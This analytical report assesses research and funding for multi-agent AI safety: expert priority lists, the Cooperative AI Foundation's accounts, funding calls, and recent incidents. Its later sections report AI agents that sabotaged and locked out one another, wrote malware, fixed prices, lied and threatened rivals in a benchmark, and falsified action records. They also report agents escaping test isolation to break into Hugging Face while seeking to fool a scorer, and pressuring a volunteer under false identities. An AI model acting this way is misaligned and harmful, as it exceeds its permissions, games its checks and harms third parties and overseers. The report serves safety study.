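Nichols and colleagues warn in the report's introduction that groups of agents raise problems of negotiation, deception and conflicting goals. Yet none of the 38 actions they propose is aimed at conflict or miscoordination between honest agents. They didn't rank the actions, so the list doesn't show how much weight the workshop gave to each.

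*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a larger exercise a year later, did rank them. It collected 68 possible projects through interviews and a workshop, where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society scored each project's importance. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each would take. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, led the study together with RAND.

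None of the 18 priorities from this process is specifically about agents interacting with each other. The name of one, "permission frameworks for AI agent interactions", is misleading. It ranked third for importance, and the experts had scored it under a longer title about how AI models interact with "the outside world". The outside world will include other agents, so the work could help, but its main purpose is to let people control what an agent is allowed to do.

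Unlike the expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues, this exercise built a measure of neglect into its scores. Gekker and colleagues counted existing projects in each area and calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1)).

An area therefore scores lower if other people already work on it. Permission frameworks scored 46 for importance but only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, so their denominator in the formula must be about 1,500. A risk management framework for agents scored 33.14 and 0.84, so its denominator is about 40. Permission frameworks must need far more effort, have far more projects under way, or both. The experts consider the priority closest to multi-agent work important, but it is not clearly cost-effective for a new funder.

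Multi-agent security is missing from this list, though it ranked eighth in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Respondents to that survey chose which categories to rate, whereas the workshop asked security experts to compare projects across the whole field, so the workshop is a somewhat better guide to what outsiders think. But multi-agent security could be missing because the experts thought little of it or because nobody proposed it, and those explanations have opposite implications for whether it is neglected.

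The two lists also shouldn't be treated as independent evidence, because Nichols and Nevo worked on both. The paper discloses that Irregular sells services that several of the recommendations would encourage people to buy. The importance scores also depend on an unusual scale. The organisers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a project that a few experts thought vital could outscore one that everyone thought important. If three out of ten experts gave a project a 5 and the rest gave it a 3, it would score 30.7, compared with 10 for a project that all ten rated 4. This could help or hurt a specialised subject like multi-agent security, depending on whether any of its enthusiasts were among the experts.

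Industry at least recognises the subject. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists collusion between agents as one of many example threats, which range from harmful outputs to tampering with a model's supply chain.

The relevance test gives a similar result. Research on hidden collusion and on malicious instructions that spread between agents passes easily. Research on protecting a model's parameters from theft fails, because the harm doesn't come from interaction between agents. CaMeL is one of the most useful defences in this section, but as tested it also fails, because it protects one agent from malicious text whether or not a second agent is involved. Work on identity passes if it reduces the harm agents do to each other, but not if it only gives one agent a better way to log in to a database. Counting all agent-security research as multi-agent safety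 would therefore overstate the amount of relevant work several times over.

### Harm without an attacker

Security researchers normally begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can do and what the defender wants to protect. This works well when outsiders hijack an agent. It also works when the agent itself is the attacker, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. That possibility is a serious concern in both lists of priorities.

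It is less helpful when nobody is attacking. Many of the same failures can then happen anyway, as these examples show.

| What happens | With an attacker | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bad information spreads | Agents repeat malicious instructions | Agents introduce errors each time they rewrite a news article |
| Private information leaks | Someone hijacks an agent that can read it | An honest agent includes too much in a summary |
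| A service is overwhelmed | A swarm of agents floods it on purpose | A coordinating agent sends too many others to it for a legitimate purpose |
| Agents collude | Someone gives them a hidden way to communicate | Pricing algorithms learn that undercutting doesn't pay |
| Agents come into conflict | A hijacked agent turns on its partners | Two faithful assistants each try to book every table in town |

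Security methods still help with some of the cases in the last column. Limiting what an agent can read reduces both accidental and deliberate leaks, and recording where information came from can expose honest mistakes as well as lies. Conflict is harder for these methods to address, because every agent may be doing what its user wants.

Anna's and Ben's restaurant assistants would pass most security checks, because each has a genuine identity and permission to make bookings, and nobody has tampered with its messages. Nichols and colleagues also want agents to stay faithful to their users' goals. In their example, an assistant that compares health insurance policies fails this test if it secretly steers its user towards one policy, but not if it makes an honest mistake. Anna's assistant passes this test even when it books every table, because it is serving Anna.

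The report also proposes limits on how many times an agent may take an action, such as charging a credit card. A limit of one booking would solve the restaurant problem. But the proposal is meant to help users control their own agents, and Anna has no reason to impose a limit that helps Ben unless his assistant has one too. The difficulty is getting both of them, or the restaurants, to adopt the rule.

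Schroeder de Witt and colleagues go further in this direction than either list of priorities. They include conflict among their ten threats, treat the presence of an attacker as a matter of degree, and discuss incentives and cryptographic commitments that could penalise an agent for breaking a promise. If Anna's assistant offered to hold one table provided Ben's did the same, such a penalty could make the offer credible. They acknowledge that it's unclear how to apply these incentives and commitments to agents that communicate in ordinary language. None of the ten threats is specifically about miscoordination, such as when two cars follow different rules for letting an ambulance through.

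A funder's criteria suggest the same division. In *Multi-Agent Security*, a page for grant applicants, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for research on weaknesses that only groups of agents have, on combinations of AI systems that get around safeguards, and on whether cooperation survives when a few members of a group are malicious. The foundation says it is unlikely to fund projects that have significant commercial value or that the private sector would probably do anyway. A company would naturally pay to keep attackers out of its own agents, but research on how honest agents from different companies should share a scarce resource has no such obvious buyer.

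The two kinds of research still depend on each other. A restaurant that wants to allow one booking per diner needs to know which assistants act for the same diner, or Anna could send ten of them. Security researchers are already working on verified identities, which would make that rule enforceable. Someone would still have to decide what limit is fair and persuade competing restaurants to adopt it.

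## How much money goes to it?

Research on multi-agent safety and cooperative AI has no obvious buyer, so it has to rely on charities, governments and universities. Until 2026, grants that clearly went to the field totaled roughly $1 million to $3 million a year. Most of this came through one charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which gets nearly all its income from one donor. In June 2026, a group of funders that includes the foundation offered up to $10 million in a single funding call, several times what the foundation awards in a year.

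### A foundation with one donor

The Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures said in a statement on the Cooperative AI Foundation's first website that it had committed $15 million to start the foundation. But a donor may take years to pay what it has promised, so the foundation's accounts are a better guide to what it can spend.

The table draws on the *Financial history* of the Cooperative AI Foundation kept by the Charity Commission, the charity regulator for England and Wales. It also draws on two sets of the foundation's audited accounts, the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) and the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024).

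| Year | Income | Total spending | Grants within that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.42 million | £0.09 million | None to institutions |
| 2023 | £1.97 million | £2.35 million | £1.81 million |
| 2024 | £2.37 million | £1.73 million | £1.03 million |

The foundation normally records the full value of a grant in the year it offers it, so the last column shows money awarded, some of which will have reached universities later. The regulator's figure for grants in 2024 is lower, at £750,000, because it covers only grants to institutions and omits £278,000 for PhD fellowships.

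Macroscopic Ventures provided about 99% of the foundation's income in both 2023 and 2024, in yearly instalments from a four-year commitment. The commitment is listed as £8.95 million in the first set of accounts and $11.4 million in the second. These are almost certainly the same commitment, since the two sums were about equal at the exchange rate of the time. It is unclear from the accounts how it relates to the original $15 million, and adding the two together would probably count some of the money twice.

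One of the instalments was for 2023, so a four-year commitment should end by 2026 at the latest. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the field's main specialist funder, may soon be short of money unless it has already secured a renewal or a new donor. The current donor, Macroscopic Ventures, also has a say in how the foundation spends its money. The foundation lists one of the donor's grantmaking officers, Jesse Clifton, as a trustee, and the trustees decide on all grants above £50,000.

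### What the grants paid for

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants in December 2024. In July 2025 it added five more and said another four were still to come. The 17 listed grants total about $3.7 million, using approximate exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 10 Swedish kronor to the dollar.

The first grant, of $500,000, went to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on the game theory that advanced AI agents would need in order to cooperate. Other large grants include $450,000 for a study of cooperation and negotiation in language models and $347,000 for measuring how cooperative competing algorithms are. The grants added in July 2025 average about $110,000, compared with $260,000 for the first 12. They include the equivalent of $64,000 for a political scientist in Uppsala to measure how well AI systems can coerce others,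 and $37,000 for a peace research institute in Stockholm to study what interacting agents could mean for international security.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants leaves out the largest single sum connected with its work. When the foundation announced its grant to Conitzer in its *Announcements*, it added that its donor would give Conitzer's laboratory another $3 million directly. That is almost as much as all 17 published grants together, so an estimate of the field's funding based only on the list would miss nearly half of the combined total.

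Some of the money on the list went to work outside multi-agent safety, because cooperative AI also includes helping people cooperate. A $233,000 grant funds work on combining many people's preferences into a single AI policy, and a $214,000 grant funds software to help human negotiators in humanitarian crises. Neither project studies a harm that arises between AI agents, so both fail the relevance test. A $500,000 project on how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another is a doubtful case. The first two grants make up 12% of the total, and all three make up 26%.

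The list also shows another connection between the people who call the area neglected. An early grant of £166,000 helped the University of Oxford hire Christian Schroeder de Witt, who later led the agenda for multi-agent security. Such connections are normal in a small field, but this one is another reason not to count the foundation's view and his as independent.

### Too little money, or too few good proposals?

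The Cooperative AI Foundation had enough cash to make more grants in 2024 than it did. It ended the year with reserves of £2.72 million, 18 times the minimum in its policy and enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending. It had planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024, depending on the quality of the proposals, and it committed £1.03 million. It received a little over 350 applications for research grants and funded three, for £657,000 in total. Two more, worth about £170,000, were waiting for revisions.

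A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the area lacked good ideas more than money. The success rate was below 1%, and a funder with money to spare had no obvious reason to turn down strong projects. On this view, spending was low because few researchers had anything worth funding, and a larger budget would mostly have paid for weaker work.

Another possible explanation is that many of the 350 applicants misunderstood what the foundation wanted. That would explain why, for 2025, it described what it funds more specifically and asked applicants for a short proposal before a full one. It also opened a separate track for early-career researchers, the group where it had found the most unmet demand. When it launched its PhD fellowships in autumn 2024, it judged 30% of the 150 applications, or about 45, to be relevant and of high quality, but it offered only 16 places, eight of them with full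 funding.

So in the same year the foundation had more money than good projects and more good students than funded places. Both can be true if the field is short of experienced researchers, since a student can apply for a fellowship years before being ready to run a project. In that case extra money would do more good spent on training than on research grants, and the results would take several years to appear.

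Student interest has continued to grow. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 places, which it describes as 35% more than for the first cohort. That would mean the first cohort had about 178 applicants, but the accounts give 150, which would make the increase 60%.

It is too early to tell what the grants have achieved. The foundation published its first impact report in March 2025, covering its work through the end of 2024. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) explains that the report mostly describes activities and the reasons for expecting them to help, because many of the funded projects had not finished. For example, 74% of those who attended the 2024 summer school said it had made them more interested in a career in cooperative AI. That is encouraging, but it measures enthusiasm, and the respondents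 had already chosen to spend four days on the subject.

### The $10 million call

The June 2026 call by the foundation, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Google.org was open to researchers anywhere in the world until early August. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) sets out four priorities:

- Testbeds: realistic environments for testing many agents at once, such as virtual marketplaces or workflows that span several organisations.
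- The science of agent networks: how groups of agents gain new capabilities, and how networks of them fail or become volatile.
- Agent infrastructure: testing the systems through which agents prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments.
- Oversight and control: ways to monitor large numbers of agents in use and limit the harm they do together.

The funders aimed the call at the part of the field that companies have the least reason to pay for. It covers agents "deployed by multiple actors" (multi-principal systems) rather than teams of agents under one owner. They expect market forces to solve some of the problems and want to pay for those that would otherwise "fall through the gaps".

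According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, projects last one or two years and fall into two tiers, one for budgets up to $300,000 and the other for budgets from $300,000 to $1 million. At the maximum budgets, $10 million would pay for 33 projects in the first tier or 10 in the second. An equal split between the tiers would pay for 16 smaller projects and five larger ones. At the average size of the foundation's published grants, about $218,000, the fund would pay for roughly 46 projects.

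The call is large compared with the number of people already in the field. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads (an assumed figure), $10 million pays for 25 people for two years. Arb Research estimated that 20 to 25 full-time equivalents worked on its two agendas about interacting AI systems in 2025. The call could therefore double that workforce while the money lasts, provided it attracts newcomers rather than only paying people who already do the work.

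But the funders have offered *up to* $10 million, so they may award less. If they were as selective as the foundation was in 2024, they would need about 1,200 applications to find 10 projects and about 3,900 to find 33. They will probably be less selective, since the grants are bigger, the partners are better known and the subject has had two more years to develop. The amount they award will be some evidence of whether the field lacked money or good proposals.

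The partners expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. By early October the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog had no post about awards, and its latest entry was from 9 September. For now the $10 million is an offer and should be counted separately from money researchers have received.

### Other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations for 2025, mostly to organisations that work on AI. Three of the recipients have a plausible connection with interacting agents:

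- The Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group, with $706,000.
- The Center on Long-Term Risk, with $200,000. The foundation has separately paid for a project there on whether AI agents might pick up goals such as spite.
- Modeling Cooperation, with $66,000.

Together they account for 2.8% of the round. That figure probably overstates the funding for research on interacting agents, because all three sums are for general support, which the recipients can spend on any of their work. Modeling Cooperation, for example, has also developed software for workshops in which people play through scenarios about AI. In addition, $332,000 of the $972,000 depends on the recipients raising matching donations elsewhere. The share falls to 0.6% if only the Center on Long-Term Risk is counted. The Cooperative AI Foundation is not among the listed recipients.

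The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants for research on emerging technologies, has a funding area for multi-agent safety. It asks for projects that prevent collusion and deception or help agents reach and enforce fair agreements, but its description of the area gives no amounts. One past project assessed whether agents can collude through hidden messages while an overseer watches them. Another studied how a single agent handles being part of the environment it acts in, so not every project is about interaction between agents.

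Government money is harder to assign to the field. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its Scaling Trust programme as open for funding. According to the foundation's text for the joint call, the programme aims to create infrastructure that lets agents make secure contracts without an intermediary, which is close to the call's third priority. A national agency's programme could easily be larger than all the foundation's grants combined, so any total that leaves it out is a minimum.

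The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, with contributions from several governments, companies and philanthropies. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology put the fund at £27 million and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), twice the value of the foundation's 17 published grants. The fields the project covers include game theory and economics, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Some of the 60 projects may therefore concern interacting agents, but the £27 million is for alignment in general.

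The largest funding call in this period came from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropy then called Open Philanthropy. In 2025 it offered $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. If even 3% of that went to work on interacting agents, it would be $1.2 million, about as much as the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded in 2024.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Status | How much is for interacting agents or cooperation? |
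|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macroscopic Ventures, to the Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million | 2021 | Pledged; the foundation recorded income of £6.8 million in 2022–2024 | All, including the foundation's running costs |
| Macroscopic Ventures, to Conitzer's laboratory | $3 million | Alongside the foundation's first major grant | Pledged | All |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 17 published grants | About $3.7 million | 2021 to July 2025 | Awarded | All, but 12–26% is not about harm between AI agents |
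| Survival and Flourishing Fund, to three organisations | $972,000 | 2025 | Recommended; $332,000 depends on matching donations | Uncertain |
| Joint call by the foundation and its partners | Up to $10 million | June 2026 | Offered | All |
| Foresight Institute | No figure | Several past projects | Awarded | Most |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | No figure | 2026 | Open for funding | Uncertain |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £27 million | February 2026 | 60 projects awarded; second round planned | Uncertain |
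| Coefficient Giving, technical safety call | $40 million | 2025 | Offered | Uncertain |

The rows can't simply be added up, because the foundation's grants come out of the $15 million in the first row.

### What share of safety funding is this?

A full estimate of spending on AI safety would have to include AI companies' budgets, which are larger than most grant programmes but rarely broken down by subject. Comparing grants for multi-agent and cooperative AI safety with other outside grants is more feasible and can at least show the order of magnitude.

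From January 2025 to June 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving's call added up to about $109 million. If the Cooperative AI Foundation kept awarding grants at its 2024 rate, it added another $2 million, for a total of $111 million. The money identifiably for work on interacting agents or cooperation is the foundation's $2 million plus $0.2 million to $1.1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, depending on which recipients count. The upper figure includes that fund's $175,000 for the Foresight Institute. Together, these amounts are 2% to 3% of the total.

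Adding the joint call of June 2026 raises the identifiable part to between $12 million and $13 million, and the share to 10% or 11%.

These shares are too high if other funders gave large sums to safety research but none to work on interacting agents. If those funders gave another $111 million over the same period, the share would be about 1% without the joint call and between 5% and 6% with it. The shares are too low if the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving funded multi-agent work under general headings. If 3% of their money went to such work, the share without the joint call would be 4% or 5%.

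A fair range for the area's share of funding is therefore 1% to 5% before June 2026 and 5% to 11% if the partners award the whole $10 million, or slightly more if the general programmes also contributed. The area's shares of listed papers in 2025 (about 3%) and of technical researchers (3% to 4%) fall within the earlier range. The area was small by every measure, but there is no clear sign that funders neglected it more than researchers did.

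Comparing the later range with the earlier one exaggerates the increase in funding, because the joint call will pay for one or two years of work and none of the partners has promised to repeat it. Spread over two years, $10 million is $5 million a year, which is still about four times what the foundation awarded in 2024.

### Why the totals can mislead

Counting a multi-year pledge entirely in the year it was made overstates funding for that year and understates it for later ones. The $15 million pledge dates from 2021, but the foundation spent £92,000 in 2022 and £2.35 million in 2023. Single grants cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The $500,000 for Conitzer's laboratory covers 2021 to 2025, so it averages about $100,000 a year, enough for one or two junior researchers.

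Money that passes through several organisations can be counted more than once. Macroscopic Ventures gives to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which in 2024 gave £55,000 to MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers. Adding up the figures for all three would count that £55,000 three times. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports the Foresight Institute, which lists the Cooperative AI Foundation among its past grantees. Because the fund's grant was for general support, outsiders can't tell whether any of Tallinn's money reached the foundation this way. The safest method is to count each sum once, at the last organisation that chose what research to support.

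Labels can cause both overcounting and undercounting. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes the work of two MATS scholars. One measured how much power language-model agents acquire, and the other tested how well models judge what they and others know. Both subjects are relevant to safety, but neither is mainly about harm between agents. On the other hand, an economist could win a national research council grant to study pricing algorithms that collude, or a security researcher could win one to study malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and no list of AI safety grants would include either. Because so much relevant research appears under other names, the missing sums could be larger than the ones in the table.

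The Cooperative AI Foundation's preference for work that isn't "likely to be done anyway" adds to this problem. The rule is sensible for a charity with limited money, but it makes the foundation's grants a poor guide to how much other funders spend.

Salaries are probably the largest omission. A grant to a professor often covers students and postdoctoral researchers while the university pays the professor, and companies pay their own research staff without announcing it as funding. For example, DeepMind researchers developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among learning agents, mostly at the company's expense, and no grant total includes that cost. The totals do include $134,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation to a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a contest at the 2023 NeurIPS conference that built on the existing tests.

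## What do AI companies and government institutes do that the counts miss?

Much of what AI companies have published about interacting agents is too recent for the existing counts, and some of it was not published as a paper. Delaney and colleagues' count of company research ended in July 2024, and Arb Research's list for the whole field ended in November 2025. Since then, Google DeepMind researchers have proposed safeguards for large networks of agents, and Anthropic has tested how copies of its models treat one another. In the summer of 2026, agents in tests at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked together without permission, and both organisations published accounts of this.

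### Could general intelligence come from a group?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five Google DeepMind researchers, argues that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general intelligence alone. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI". Most safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer could test and add safeguards to before release.

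Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. None of them could write the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to spread because businesses will want cheaper specialists instead of using an expensive, powerful model for every task. Common communication standards make it easier for these specialists to find and hire one another. In their account, the network grows denser as connecting agents gets easier, until the agents can collectively do what people would call general intelligence in a single system.

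People might not notice when this happened, because there would be no launch and no single system to test. A better program for distributing tasks could also make the change sudden. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, and for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many kinds of thinking.

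They propose four layers of defence: rules for the markets in which agents trade, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The first layer would keep agents in a "sandbox economy", partly or wholly cut off from the open internet and real financial systems. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each layer missed a tenth of dangerous events (an invented figure), one event in 10,000 would get past all four if their failures were independent, but one in ten would if they all missed the same events because of a shared weakness.

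This argument is about a future network and has no experiment behind it. It depends on groups of specialist agents remaining cheaper or better than one strong general model. Someone would also have to make every company use the sandbox. Agents are useful largely because they can act on the open internet, so a company that kept its agents inside would lose business to one that didn't.

### What copies of Claude do with conflicting instructions

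Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that a count of papers can easily miss because Anthropic published them as a post on its website. In one, three copies of the same Claude model had access to the same server software. Each was instructed to rewrite it in a different programming language and started without information about the other two. Anthropic ran this four-hour experiment 120 times for each model it tested.

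Copies of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, locking each other out and writing self-replicating malware. The models differed more in how the conflict ended. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents realised the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, apologised, removed their malware and asked for a person to step in.

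The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because its copies sometimes shut the others out before restoring their access and making peace. On a real server, shutting them out might already have caused damage. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and let the fastest version win. The agent using the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When it won, the losers gave up their own assignments. This was better than sabotage, but the agents' deal overrode two of the three sets of instructions. If each set had come from a different person, two people would have had their instructions dropped because of a contest they never agreed to.

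The experiment came closer to a multi-principal system than most older studies, because the agents' instructions conflicted. The situation was also unusually bad, since only one language could win and each agent had enough control of the server to lock out the rest. The results show how these models behave once in such a conflict, but not how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. A truce may also be easier between copies of Claude than between Claude and another company's model.

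Anthropic found other problems that come from copies acting alike. In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time. In one run of another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Copies can all make the same mistake at once, while the mistakes of a mixed group might vary in kind and timing.

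Copies also colluded. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, with each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices exactly by reading one another's public listings. Two copies of GPT-4 kept prices high in a similar market in 2024, so the problem has persisted in newer models.

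### When a group does better than one agent

If Tomašev and colleagues are right, groups should be able to do things their members can't. Anthropic's results on this are mixed. In one test, 45 agents used a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, while other agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code. With a model called Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

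That is about 9.9 flaws per million tokens for the group and 3.2 for the independent agents. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the independent agents were told to focus on. Without those, the group's rate falls to about 4.9, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the two methods found largely different flaws.

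Groups did much worse at making decisions. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time. Those groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because their members relied on what they all knew and gave too little weight to what only one of them knew.

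A patchwork of agents would have to overcome this weakness to become generally intelligent. The Mythos 5 result suggests that better models may largely overcome it, but even groups of Mythos 5 copies did worse than one well-informed copy.

### What system cards test

AI companies usually publish a system card with each model they release, which reports how they tested the model's abilities and safety. William Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that system cards contain almost no tests of interacting agents. He named two exceptions, some "basic multi-agent capability evaluations" in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and a benchmark called Vending-Bench Arena.

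Vending-Bench Arena grew out of a test for single agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent that runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It manages stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In Arena, agents compete against each other, as the co-founder of the company behind both tests explains in a talk, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026). He says a run lasts 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on his list.

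Agents succeed in Arena by making money, and cartels make money, so a high score is not a sign of safety. The evidence about safety comes from how the agents earned their profits. According to Anderson, Claude models in the game lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic blamed training specific to business tasks and training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. When it left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The test therefore exposed a fault that Anthropic could fix, and also a trade-off, since training models to protect themselves had apparently made them more willing to exploit others.

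Anderson's claim about system cards is plausible, but it rests on his own reading. He doesn't list the cards he checked or define a multi-agent evaluation, and his employer, the Cooperative AI Foundation, funds research in this area. Google DeepMind's weaker claim that "most" safety evaluations test models in isolation isn't independent confirmation, because the company partnered with the foundation on the June funding call. A looser definition could change the answer by including tests in which a lead agent delegates work to helpers, but those mostly measure teamwork. Cards published since August could also change the answer.

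Even an accurate count of multi-agent tests in system cards would understate what companies do. Anthropic ran its conflicting-instructions experiment on five or more models and published it as research, not in a system card. But a research post doesn't commit a company to repeating the test on its next model, or to delaying a release if the result is bad. If multi-agent tests are missing from system cards, companies may be studying the problem without using the results to decide what to release.

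### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own task, and the company meant to keep the agents separate from each other and from the internet. Hundreds of them found a way to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for help. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board.

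OpenAI saw several warning signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A team saw agents using the board in late May. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to the board but decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the service, so OpenAI repaired it, blocked some of their methods and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had understood the importance of the messages. Agents set up a new board the next day.

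The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems. One of the three investigators came from another research organisation, Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

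OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them used the board. But of the 533 agents that were on it at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack. The agents on the board were mostly ones that had got stuck. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198.

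METR describes several ways in which the agents influenced one another:

- They shared discoveries. When one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it, hundreds dropped what they were doing to join the attack.
- They gave each other work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that led back to it.
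- They put pressure on each other. Recruiters looked for agents that had little chance of finishing their own tasks and urged them to run risky experiments for the benefit of the group.
- They followed their peers. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they were inclined to help the others and thought the research would be useful.

The agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, since many already believed their tasks were impossible.

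The incident fits the report's definition of collusion. Working together clearly made the agents more capable. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. It's less certain that working together also made them behave worse because, as Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Training a model to admit that it can't do a task might have prevented the incident, which is ordinary single-agent alignment. Still, a test of one agent could not have shown that 700 would join an attack.

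All of the agents also belonged to OpenAI. About 95% ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol. The attack therefore provides little evidence about how agents from different companies would treat one another.

The investigation's limits leave much uncertain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test. A large group of agents, including the attack's main coordinators,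 stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events before 14 July and excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

### Agents that left each other messages in a British test

UK AISI found a smaller case on 28 July while testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access allowed and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

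In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

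The interaction was a minor part of this incident, since most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. But it affects how reliable such tests are. Evaluators repeat a test many times to estimate how often something happens, and they normally treat each run as a separate observation. If an agent can use what an earlier one left behind, the runs are no longer independent, and 122 of them provide less information than 122 separate trials would. Evaluators therefore need to know whether agents can affect one another even when they only want to study single agents.

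### Did the incidents lead to more work?

OpenAI's technical report ends with a plan of 34 numbered measures. Two are explicitly about interaction between agents. One would expand training and evaluations so that agents can handle messages from unverified sources. The other would require staff to escalate certain problems, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Many of the other 32 would also help. For example, stronger barriers between test environments would leave agents fewer ways to interact. Most of the plan, though, deals with security, monitoring and the behaviour of individual models.

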